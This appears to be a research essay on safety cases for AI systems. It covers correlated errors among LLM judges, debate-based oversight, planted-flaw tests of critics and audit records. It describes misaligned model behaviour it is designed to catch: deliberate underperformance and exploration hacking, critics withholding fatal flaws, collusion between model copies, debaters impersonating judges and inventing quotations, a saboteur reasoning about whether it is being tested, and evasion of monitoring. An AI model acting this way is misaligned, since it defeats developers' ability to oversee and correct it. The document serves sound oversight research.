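The overlap between two critics' findings is a reasonable guide to how complete their search is if they work independently and every defeater is equally easy to find. Suppose a safety case has 30 serious defeaters, and eight of them depend on something neither critic can recognise. The first critic finds 20 of the other 22, and the second finds 18. Even if they search those 22 independently, they will have about 16 in common (20 × 18 / 22). That overlap makes the search look almost complete, because the method gives a good estimate of the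 number of defeaters the critics can see, but the other eight remain in the case.

Research on software inspections gives this worry some support. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used data from inspections of requirements documents to compare several capture-recapture models. The models tended to underestimate the number of defects and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

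For two inspectors, El-Emam and Laitenberger favour a version by Chapman, which corrects a bias in small samples. Their evidence is a computer simulation in which the method led to better decisions than never inspecting a document twice. For the two pairs of lists above, Chapman's version gives totals of 29.7 and 22.5, so it hardly changes the results. No version can estimate the number of defeaters that every critic is certain to miss, because those defeaters appear in none of the lists.

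The method is still useful as a warning. A small overlap between the critics' lists suggests that many defeaters remain unfound, unless the critics were looking for different kinds of flaw or padded their lists with false alarms. A large overlap is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the search is nearly complete or that the critics miss the same defeaters.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

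Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

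Shared errors also affect judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company.

Similarity is hard to measure because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Two independent models with 90 per cent accuracy are both right on 81 per cent of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this with a measure that has the same form as Cohen's kappa. They calculate observed agreement from the probabilities each model assigns to the possible answers. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy, so a score of zero means the models are no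 more alike than independent ones would be.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this. In a separate experiment, all nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy, so they didn't only favour their own answers. These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues accept that the tests don't establish what causes the similarity or how far it extends to free-form writing.

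*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. A few of the answer keys may be wrong, but the failures probably reflect a real shared blind spot. These questions make up only about 1.3 per cent of the test, far less than the 20 per cent in the example of the five critics. However, a model taking an exam is given the exact problem to think about, whereas a critic has to notice an unstated assumption for itself.

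### How many independent opinions is a panel worth?

A developer might hope to reduce shared errors by taking a vote among several models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, their votes are worth about as much as those of

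n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With ρ = 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when they agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time.

Human annotators were much more independent, with an equivalent figure of 5.8. But the answer counted as correct was whichever one most of 100 annotators had chosen, and they disagreed about many items. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose.

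Studies of other tasks found broadly similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts checked product information for online shops. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel still did better than any single judge, whereas Kohli's panel never clearly beat its best member. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at an average of 0.77 over 568 questions. Earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from different questions and a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

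*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the most relevant test of newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. They were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

| Panel | Average correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
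|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Among the strongest models, choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a smaller open-weight one.

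A panel of accurate judges with correlated errors can be better than a panel of less accurate judges whose errors are independent. Two judges that each err 8 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, will both be wrong on about 5 per cent of items. Two independent judges that each err 34 per cent of the time will both be wrong on about 12 per cent. The correlation mainly limits how much the second accurate judge adds. If the two accurate judges' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.6 per cent of items.

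Hossain and colleagues also found that adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the panel's equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Weak judges can make a vote wrong, but weak critics do less harm because engineers can check each objection and only one critic has to raise a fatal one. Unusual critics may therefore be more valuable for finding defeaters than these voting results suggest, though they would also add false alarms.

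In the example of the five critics, the correlation between any two critics' misses is 0.58, close to the 0.56 for the three frontier judges. The example is therefore less extreme than it may have seemed, but the similarity doesn't show that the judges have a 20 per cent blind spot, because different patterns of error can produce the same average. Hossain and colleagues demonstrated this by changing the reference answers so that a group of judges with a known bias was wrong together. The average correlation between the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

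All these figures come from tasks in which a model picks an answer, assigns a label or gives a probability. Nobody seems to have measured how often several models miss the same defeater in a safety case. Critics can differ more when they write their own objections, but if an assumption is missing from the research literature, it could be missing from all their training data.

### Safety techniques that fail together

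Correlated failures can also weaken a safety case's evidence before any critic reads it. Authors may cite several alignment techniques as layers of protection, expecting one to hold if another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this protection depends on the techniques failing independently. If ten techniques each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they all fail in exactly the same circumstances.

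To see which is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are relatively cheap to use with current models: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements. They found that all three were vulnerable to the same five conditions:

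- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in a sudden jump.
- The model learns early in its development to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes much broader misbehaviour.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training that appear only in new situations.

The two techniques that use AI supervision were also vulnerable to collusion between models. Counting these three techniques as independent layers in a safety case would therefore greatly overstate the protection they provide.

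Some other techniques had different weaknesses. Representation engineering, which detects and alters patterns inside a model, and debate between models each covered most of the other's weaknesses, but it is not yet clear whether they would work well together. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable to models learning the wrong things from alignment training.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They mark each technique as vulnerable, not vulnerable or unclear, but don't estimate how likely any of the failures is. Some of the marks are also debatable. For example, in iterated amplification, people break a hard task into smaller ones for AI systems. Dung and Mai mark this technique as not vulnerable to deception or collusion in their summary table, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

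Even so, authors could use such a table to check a safety case. If a case relies on all three kinds of training, a reviewer can attach the same defeater to each: "Unless the model has learned to behave well only during training". Under Assurance 2.0, all three would then be unsupported until someone answered it.

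## Setting models against each other: debate

A model that is merely asked for defeaters has little incentive to find the most serious one. Debate adds that incentive by training two models to win an argument. One defends a claim, the other attacks it, and a judge decides which was right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. In its version, two agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information.

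### From a whole safety case to one file

When the debaters' full reasoning is too long to show a person, the judge doesn't have to examine all of it. As OpenAI describes the method, the debaters can move to simpler and simpler factual disputes until they reach one that the judge can settle.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about the sabotage case. Alice claims that the model cannot covertly sabotage its developer, because it failed all 200 tasks. Bob says it failed on purpose. Alice answers that the failures look like honest mistakes. In task 31, for example, the model planted a flaw so clumsily that the monitor caught it at once. Bob replies that the model had first written a subtle flaw in task 31 and then replaced it. Alice says the first version would never have worked. The judge can now run that version to see who is right, without reading the other 199 logs.

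Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If the model did hold back, Alice needs an innocent explanation for every log, while Bob needs only one that she can't explain away. But if the model never wrote the subtle version down, there is no such log, and Bob has no evidence to show the judge even though his objection is correct.

### What the critic gains by attacking

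In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model this way on mathematics problems. Alice solved a problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether her answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

Rewards like these penalise a debater for withholding a defeater. Suppose a fatal flaw in a safety case would win Bob 90 per cent of the votes, and a trivial one 20 per cent. Each time he raises the trivial flaw instead of the fatal one, his reward is 0.7 lower, so training should make him report the fatal flaw more often. A critic that is simply asked for defeaters has no such incentive.

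However, Bob also gets more reward by attacking claims that are true. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. A developer should therefore expect a critic trained in this way to object to every safety case, good or bad. An objection alone is no evidence of a flaw, so somebody has to check whether it is correct. If the critic is trying to win, a concession would be more informative than an ordinary critic's silence, because conceding lowers the critic's reward.

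### Do two copies of one model stay opponents?

Debate has involved near-identical opponents from the start. Quanta Magazine describes the original idea as posing a question to two similar copies of a strong model. Kenton and colleagues used a single model for both debaters, with a different prompt for each.

The copies did compete: when the researchers matched versions from different stages of training against each other, Alice and Bob both got better at beating a fixed opponent, at least early in training. But neither had a goal concerning the mathematics itself, whereas two copies of a misaligned model might both have the goal of getting the safety case approved. They could then argue fiercely about a mislabelled log and never mention the fatal flaw. This would not reduce their combined reward, which is always 1. Training can still end this collusion, because it rewards each role separately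 and would favour a Bob that pointed out the flaw.

One of the experiments tested something close to collusion. The researchers told Alice to give wrong answers and told Bob to mislead the judge, including by defending Alice's wrong answers. Even with a weakened judge, training overcame Alice's instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the misleading prompts. Bob kept inventing errors and bluffing. Alice's result is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. A prompt is probably much easier to override than an aim a model has learned, and solving the problems was an easy way for Alice to win.

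### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on this method. Its example is a slightly superhuman agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. Another copy of the model advises the staff but can't run code.

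Their central claim is that debate training can put an upper limit on the share of the model's outputs that are misaligned, as long as the model does not deliberately underperform during training. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so in practice the limit is on the error rate. The safety case rests on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | A doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to debate about as well as it can | Further training brings little improvement, and the model is not holding back | Nobody knows how to show that it is not holding back |
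| A model that debates that well is rarely wrong | A proof about the debate rules, and trials of human judges | Judges may share a bias that debaters can exploit |
| The error rate stays low in use | Debate training continues while the model works | The company may retrain too seldom |
| A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | The offline datacentre, the resets and an analysis of possible attacks | Small errors may add up over many runs |

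The proof in the second row would compare a real debate with an imaginary one, far too long to run, in which the debaters make every possible argument and counterargument and people judge every branch. Buhl and colleagues compare debate to Go, where one game between strong players gives some information about all the moves they could have made. Good debaters should anticipate how each line of argument would end and follow the one that matters.

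The last row requires a calculation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a run involves 1,000 actions, the error rate is at most 0.1 per cent, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors occur independently, only about one run in nine million will contain ten or more. But an average of one error per run could also mean ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others. A misaligned model could carry out sabotage by bunching its errors like that, so the developer needs a limit on errors within each run as well as on average.

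Buhl and colleagues restrict the case to low-stakes settings, where a small number of bad actions can't do much damage. The case doesn't cover a model that could cause a catastrophe with one action, because training after the mistake would come too late.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can also win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 small steps, one of which is wrong. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, but if he has to choose one step to challenge, he has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing the flawed one.

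*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's job. He now assigns a probability to each step, and Alice has to say which probability is wrong and in which direction. If Bob gives every step 99.9 per cent and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

so he can cast doubt on the conclusion without locating the flaw. Alice can't easily show that any particular figure is too low, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

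This protocol is useful only where small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer, a condition called stability. Buhl and colleagues say the protocol gives no answer without stability, which is safe but unhelpful. They had no evidence yet that stability would hold for the questions an AI company cares about.

### The assumption that brings the circularity back

The proviso about underperforming is the weakest part of the sketch. Training can only reward what a model does. If Bob mentions a fatal flaw in one debate out of 1,000, he will almost certainly mention it in 10,000 debates, and the reward will make him do it more often. If he mentions it in one debate out of a million, there is a 99 per cent chance that he never mentions it in those 10,000, in which case training has nothing to reinforce. Deliberately avoiding a strategy so that training can't reinforce it is called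 exploration hacking.

Debate is supposed to replace trust in the critic with an incentive to expose flaws. That incentive works only if the critic tries to win, and a model that failed the sabotage tasks on purpose could also underperform on purpose in debate training. The main reason to expect the critic to try to win is that it isn't scheming, so the circularity described earlier has moved from the review of the safety case to the training of the critic.

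Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to get robust evidence against exploration hacking, and call this "a major gap in our current sketch". They also leave the evidence box blank for the claim that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, which they describe as mostly a hunch. But they think ruling out exploration hacking is more tractable than detecting scheming, which is hard even to define. A developer would only have to show that the model is not passing up substantial reward in a game whose rewards are known.

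This is an improvement because reward can be measured numerically, unlike scheming. But to tell whether the model has passed up a winning objection, a developer still needs some idea of what that objection would have been. One suggested method is to let a trusted model try many times and keep its best attempt. If it finds a winning objection that the stronger model never raises, the stronger model is probably holding back. This check doesn't rely on the stronger model's honesty, but it can't reveal objections that only the stronger model could have found.

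Another suggestion is to train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably playing as well as she could. But if Bob comes from the same model and is holding back too, Alice's reward will also stay high, so the result is reassuring only if the developer has another reason to think Bob is trying. Buhl and colleagues also suggest looking for signs of holding back inside the model, and strongly expect that new techniques of this kind will be necessary.

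The judge presents a similar problem. People can't judge every debate in training, so the sketch uses a model that simulates their judgement. That model might deliberately misrepresent their judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues would respond with evidence that the judge is incapable of such deception, but they accept that this argument may fail for very capable judges. Overall, they consider the case "not strong with current techniques".

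### Early experiments with critics and debaters

The sketch also assumes that debate helps judges reach the truth. The first evidence for this came from critics working alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two studies, by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's CriticGPT researchers (2024), in which critiques written by models helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also invented problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise.

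The debate studies of 2023 and 2024 mostly used questions about a short story that the judge could read only in quotations chosen by the debaters. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. But the comparison somewhat disadvantaged consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and human consultants often misled judges by obscuring the evidence. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that an AI judge in one of the studies believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time.

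*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge and still found that training the debaters made the judge's verdicts more accurate. But when judges could see all the material, debate helped little or not at all. A safety case reviewer is probably between a judge who can see all the material and one who can't, because they have access to every log but no time to read them all.

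### Newer models and a single critique

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of newer models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair answered the question, and a critic built on the same model said whether it agreed. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table compares this setup with consultancy, using an average F1 score for spotting correct and incorrect answers.

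| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

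In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts reviewed under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when there was a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests it would be sensible for developers to test whether a critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before they rely on it.

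Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument hardly changed the verdicts, so one independent critique may be enough for a review. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, an online discussion of the experiments, objected that a critic free to agree isn't really an opponent, and the researchers accepted this. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead has the models cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can check, and the judge's accuracy rose by an average of 12.9 per cent. Cooperation may suit honest models better than debate does, but it gives a misaligned model less reason to expose a flaw.

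### People gained more than most models did

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known technologies. Each copy got three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
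|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The models started with much more knowledge of the topics, so they had less to gain. Carro and colleagues chose the human judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

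The human result is encouraging for debate, but 57.6 per cent accuracy is not far above chance. If a safety case had a 30 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw, and a judge with that accuracy who was equally likely to be wrong in either direction declared it sound, the chance of a flaw would fall only to about 24 per cent. Just over a quarter of the judgements were made with at least 85 per cent confidence after a debate, and these were right 75 per cent of the time. That accuracy would lower the chance of a flaw to about 13 per cent.

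### How debaters learned to fool the judge

None of these judges faced debaters trained against them. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes the worry that models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify. The Google DeepMind experiment put a judge under that kind of pressure.

When Alice trained without an opponent, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30 per cent of the way through training she did this in about 90 per cent of her solutions. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob criticising her, she stopped using such tricks, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained her on the correct answers. The gain over training without Bob is small, but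 her accuracy then held steady, which is probably more important because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

In early trials Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words or fewer, and they think that without some such restriction, debate training by default produces debaters that fool the judge. When they weakened the judge, Bob easily swayed it by making up quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the question. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the judge more reliable, even though she responded with capital letters and accusations.

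A 150-word limit would be a serious handicap in a safety case, where explaining why an inference fails may take several pages. Bob also struggled to learn honest persuasion. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He improved only slowly, although he could learn to recognise wrong answers himself.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discuss it. Outnumbered copies gave up the correct answer 25.8 per cent of the time when they held it, and corrected a wrong answer 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, outnumbered judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up correct ones.

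### Weighing evidence is not like checking a proof

A mathematical answer is wrong if one necessary step is wrong, so it makes sense for a debate to concentrate on that step. But a safety case can be weak even if every fact in it is correct, because it gives the facts too much weight together. In the earlier example of ten papers that all relied on one theory, Bob can't win by disputing any single result. He can point out that the papers share an assumption, but he and Alice then have to argue about how likely the theory is to be false. The chance of scheming was about 2.5 per cent when the theory had a 10 per cent chance of being false, and it would be about 0.3 per cent if that chance were 1 per cent. The judge can't settle which figure is right by opening a file.

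Buhl and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Researchers know some things from long experience and may be unable to defend them step by step. False conclusions can also look valid if a term changes meaning between branches. In the branch about the tests, "sabotage" might mean planting obvious bugs, while in the top claim it means any harmful act. A judge who sees only the end of one branch wouldn't notice. Some forms of debate let Bob cross-examine Alice about such inconsistencies, but the prover-estimator version does not.

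Close decisions are likely to fail the stability condition too. If the ten papers had been independent, and each result had been twice as likely if the model was not scheming, the chance of scheming would have been about 0.02 per cent. With a ratio of 1.8 instead of two, it would have been about 0.07 per cent. A company that accepts a risk of up to 0.05 per cent would release the model in the first case but not in the second, and nobody can estimate such ratios that precisely. Prover-estimator debate might therefore return no answer in close decisions, where the company most needs one.

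The judge could instead consider the whole argument. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan of this kind, in which the debate is one continuous conversation and the judge doesn't have to focus on a single disputed point. This should make debate less brittle, but some questions would take extremely large resources to resolve, and others might be impossible. The judge would also again have to do the hardest part, which is combining uncertain and overlapping pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues think people do this systematically badly.

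## Checks that do not depend on the subject model

Debate gives a critic a reason to expose flaws, but only if the critic is trying to win. A developer can also look for checks that would still work if the subject model were misaligned. Such a check can give the developer a reason to expect honest reports without assuming that the model is aligned, or it can make the safety case depend less on the absence of reported defeaters.

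### A different critic

The simplest change is to use a critic from another developer, which removes the circularity because the safety case is not about that model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) similarly advises Anthropic to use several different language models for important reviews, such as scanning training environments for incentives to seek power, ideally with people verifying the models' judgements. The aim is to reduce the risk that models collude or that one of them misses something important.

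The main drawback of using an outside model as the critic is confidentiality. Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, and labelled four of them as intellectual property. Anthropic would have to send passages like these to a competitor's model or let the critic work without them. Running an openly available model on the company's own machines avoids this problem, but that model may be a weaker critic. The outside model could also be misaligned, and it will probably share some of the subject model's blind spots.

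An older model from the same developer can read everything, and people have had longer to examine it. Anthropic did something similar when it relied largely on the older Opus 4.5 to grade a test of whether Opus 4.6, acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. But an older model isn't necessarily trustworthy. METR had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently when its written reasoning was turned off. The developer therefore has to vet the older model by other means, such as evaluations that people have checked by hand, and do so again whenever it adopts a newer critic. An older critic will also miss flaws that only a stronger model could find, and whatever made the new model misaligned may have affected its predecessor too.

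### Planting flaws in the sabotage case

A planted-flaw test replaces the assumption that the critic is honest with a measured reporting rate. Suppose engineers want to test a critic on the sabotage case. They write ten versions of each of four serious flaws and put each version into its own copy of the case, since a copy full of flaws would give the test away. They also include ten unaltered copies to count false alarms. These are invented results:

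| Planted flaw | Kind | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| The logs carry the version number of an earlier model | Undermining | 10 of 10 |
| The scores leave out 15 of the 200 tasks without explanation | Undermining | 9 of 10 |
| The monitor in the tests was much stricter than the one in real use | Undercutting | 6 of 10 |
| The case no longer says that the company trained the model to succeed at the tasks | Undercutting | 3 of 10 |

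The critic reported 28 of the 40 flaws, or 70 per cent. If the real case had a 30 per cent chance of a fatal flaw and the critic found nothing, the chance would fall to about 11 per cent at that detection rate. But engineers can check version numbers and count tasks themselves, so any fatal flaw that remains is more likely to be in the reasoning. The critic reported only nine of the 20 reasoning flaws, or 45 per cent. At that rate, the chance of a fatal flaw would fall only to about 19 per cent.

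Twenty flaws are also a small sample. The true rate for flaws in the reasoning could plausibly be from 23 to 68 per cent, which puts the remaining chance between 12 and 25 per cent. These ranges are too narrow, because ten versions of one flaw are not independent tests.

High reporting rates are expensive to establish. Relying on silence alone took a rate of about 98 per cent in the earlier example. If the critic's true rate were only 98 per cent, the chance of reporting 149 planted flaws without a miss would be

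0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 4.9%.

To be 95 per cent confident that the critic's detection rate is at least 98 per cent, the engineers would have to plant 149 flaws and see the critic report every one. Inventing that many different serious flaws could easily take longer than writing the safety case.

### Planted flaws may be easier than real ones

Engineers will tend to plant flaws that they can describe clearly. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much this matters, from a test of Anthropic's own audit that used misaligned models instead of flawed paragraphs. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models' behaviour, and a researcher who then had two hours to identify the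 saboteurs classified all five models correctly.

The automated auditor surfaced only one of the three saboteurs on its own. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but those findings were lost when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. People who use an AI critic on a safety case should therefore read its most serious individual objections as well as its overall verdict.

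Treutlein and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they did not train the three saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made all three easy targets. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already made the same objection to earlier tests of this kind. METR was not surprised that auditors could catch behaviour so broad, common and easy to trigger, and was unsure whether they would catch anything rarer or more sophisticated.

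One remedy is to test the critic on honest mistakes that reviewers found in early drafts of safety cases, rather than on planted flaws. For example, Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 report after METR's comments, and METR then withdrew eight of its objections. A developer could give a critic the uncorrected draft of such a report and count how many of the known objections it raises. This would test the critic on flaws as subtle as those in real safety cases, but it would leave out any that the reviewers missed. The drafts and reviews would also have to be unpublished, or the critic might have seen the answers during training.

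### The critic may recognise the test

A misaligned critic could plausibly report only the planted flaws, because models do think about whether they are being tested. One of the saboteurs in Anthropic's experiment, which nobody had trained to evade the audit, asked itself "Is this real or a test?" when it received an unauthorised request. It reasoned that refusing might build trust and win it more autonomy for later sabotage.

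Engineers can measure how recognisable their planted flaws are by showing outside engineers, or an unrelated model, a planted flaw next to a real one from an old draft and asking which was planted. If the guesses are right about half the time, the planted flaws are reasonably convincing, but the critic may still be better at telling planted flaws from real ones than whoever took the test.

Engineers could also plant flaws in every routine review instead of holding separate tests. Suppose half of the serious flaws a critic sees are planted and it can't tell which. Each flaw it withholds then has an even chance of being planted and lowering its measured score. If it withholds five, the chance that none of them was planted is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. A low score wouldn't show whether the critic had withheld flaws or missed them, but the developer would know not to treat a lack of reported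 flaws as evidence that there are none. Somebody would have to keep a secret register of the planted flaws and remove every one before the release decision, because any that remained would be real flaws.

### Records of what the model wrote, read and left out

Complete records let people check what a critic found without relying on its own account. If the company keeps everything the critic read and wrote, including its reasoning, a reviewer can see whether it opened the logs and whether it found a flaw that is missing from the final list. When a model drafts the case, records also show which test results it read but did not cite.

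Reading the records takes more work than storing them. In 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all of it. If a company monitored a random 10 per cent of its critic's sessions, it would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the one session in which the critic dropped a fatal defeater.

Even complete records contain only what the model put into words. In 2025, METR warned that a model might learn to act on misaligned goals without writing them down, especially if its training had discouraged such reasoning. If a record shows the critic dropping a defeater, that is strong evidence against the critic, but a record that shows no such problem is only weak evidence in its favour.

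Defeater Cards, which Gohar and colleagues proposed in 2026, are a smaller kind of record. Each card documents one defeater by answering six questions: what, when, who, where, why and how. Gohar and colleagues derived 16 criteria for the answers from their literature survey. A card should give the reasons for taking the defeater seriously or dismissing it, for instance, and the risk that remains after any repair. It should also give the background and expertise of each contributor, "human or automated". This is an invented card for the sabotage case:

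| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Unless the model recognised the tasks as tests and failed them on purpose |
| When | Before release, in a review of the second draft |
| Who | Raised by an AI critic from another developer, which had the case but not the logs; confirmed as reasonable by an evaluation engineer |
| Where | The inference from the failed tasks to the model's behaviour inside the company |
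| Why | The scores would look the same if the model were hiding its ability, which could change the release decision |
| How | Train the model to succeed at similar tasks and repeat the test. Remaining doubt: it may hold back in training too |

The "who" entry matters most for an alignment case. If the subject model dismissed a defeater as unimportant, a later reader should know to look at it again. The card should name the exact model and what it was given to read, because "automated" could mean either an unrelated critic or the subject model itself.

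Cards take time to fill in, and they exist only for defeaters that somebody raised, so a withheld defeater has no card. Gohar and colleagues have tried the format on two systems and left user studies for later, so it isn't yet clear whether cards help reviewers in practice.

### Human authors, and no credit for silence

If people write the safety case and the model only criticises it, this prevents the selective authorship described earlier, but it takes expert time. It doesn't make the model a more honest critic. It also leaves a gap if the model helped to produce the evidence, as Opus 4.6 did, because people could then write an honest case based on corrupted scores.

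A stricter policy is to require the developer to answer every objection the critic raises, and to give the case no credit when the critic raises none. The case then doesn't depend on the critic's honesty, even if the circularity argument is entirely correct. Because the critic's silence earns no credit, the developer needs other evidence to lower the estimated chance of a fatal flaw.

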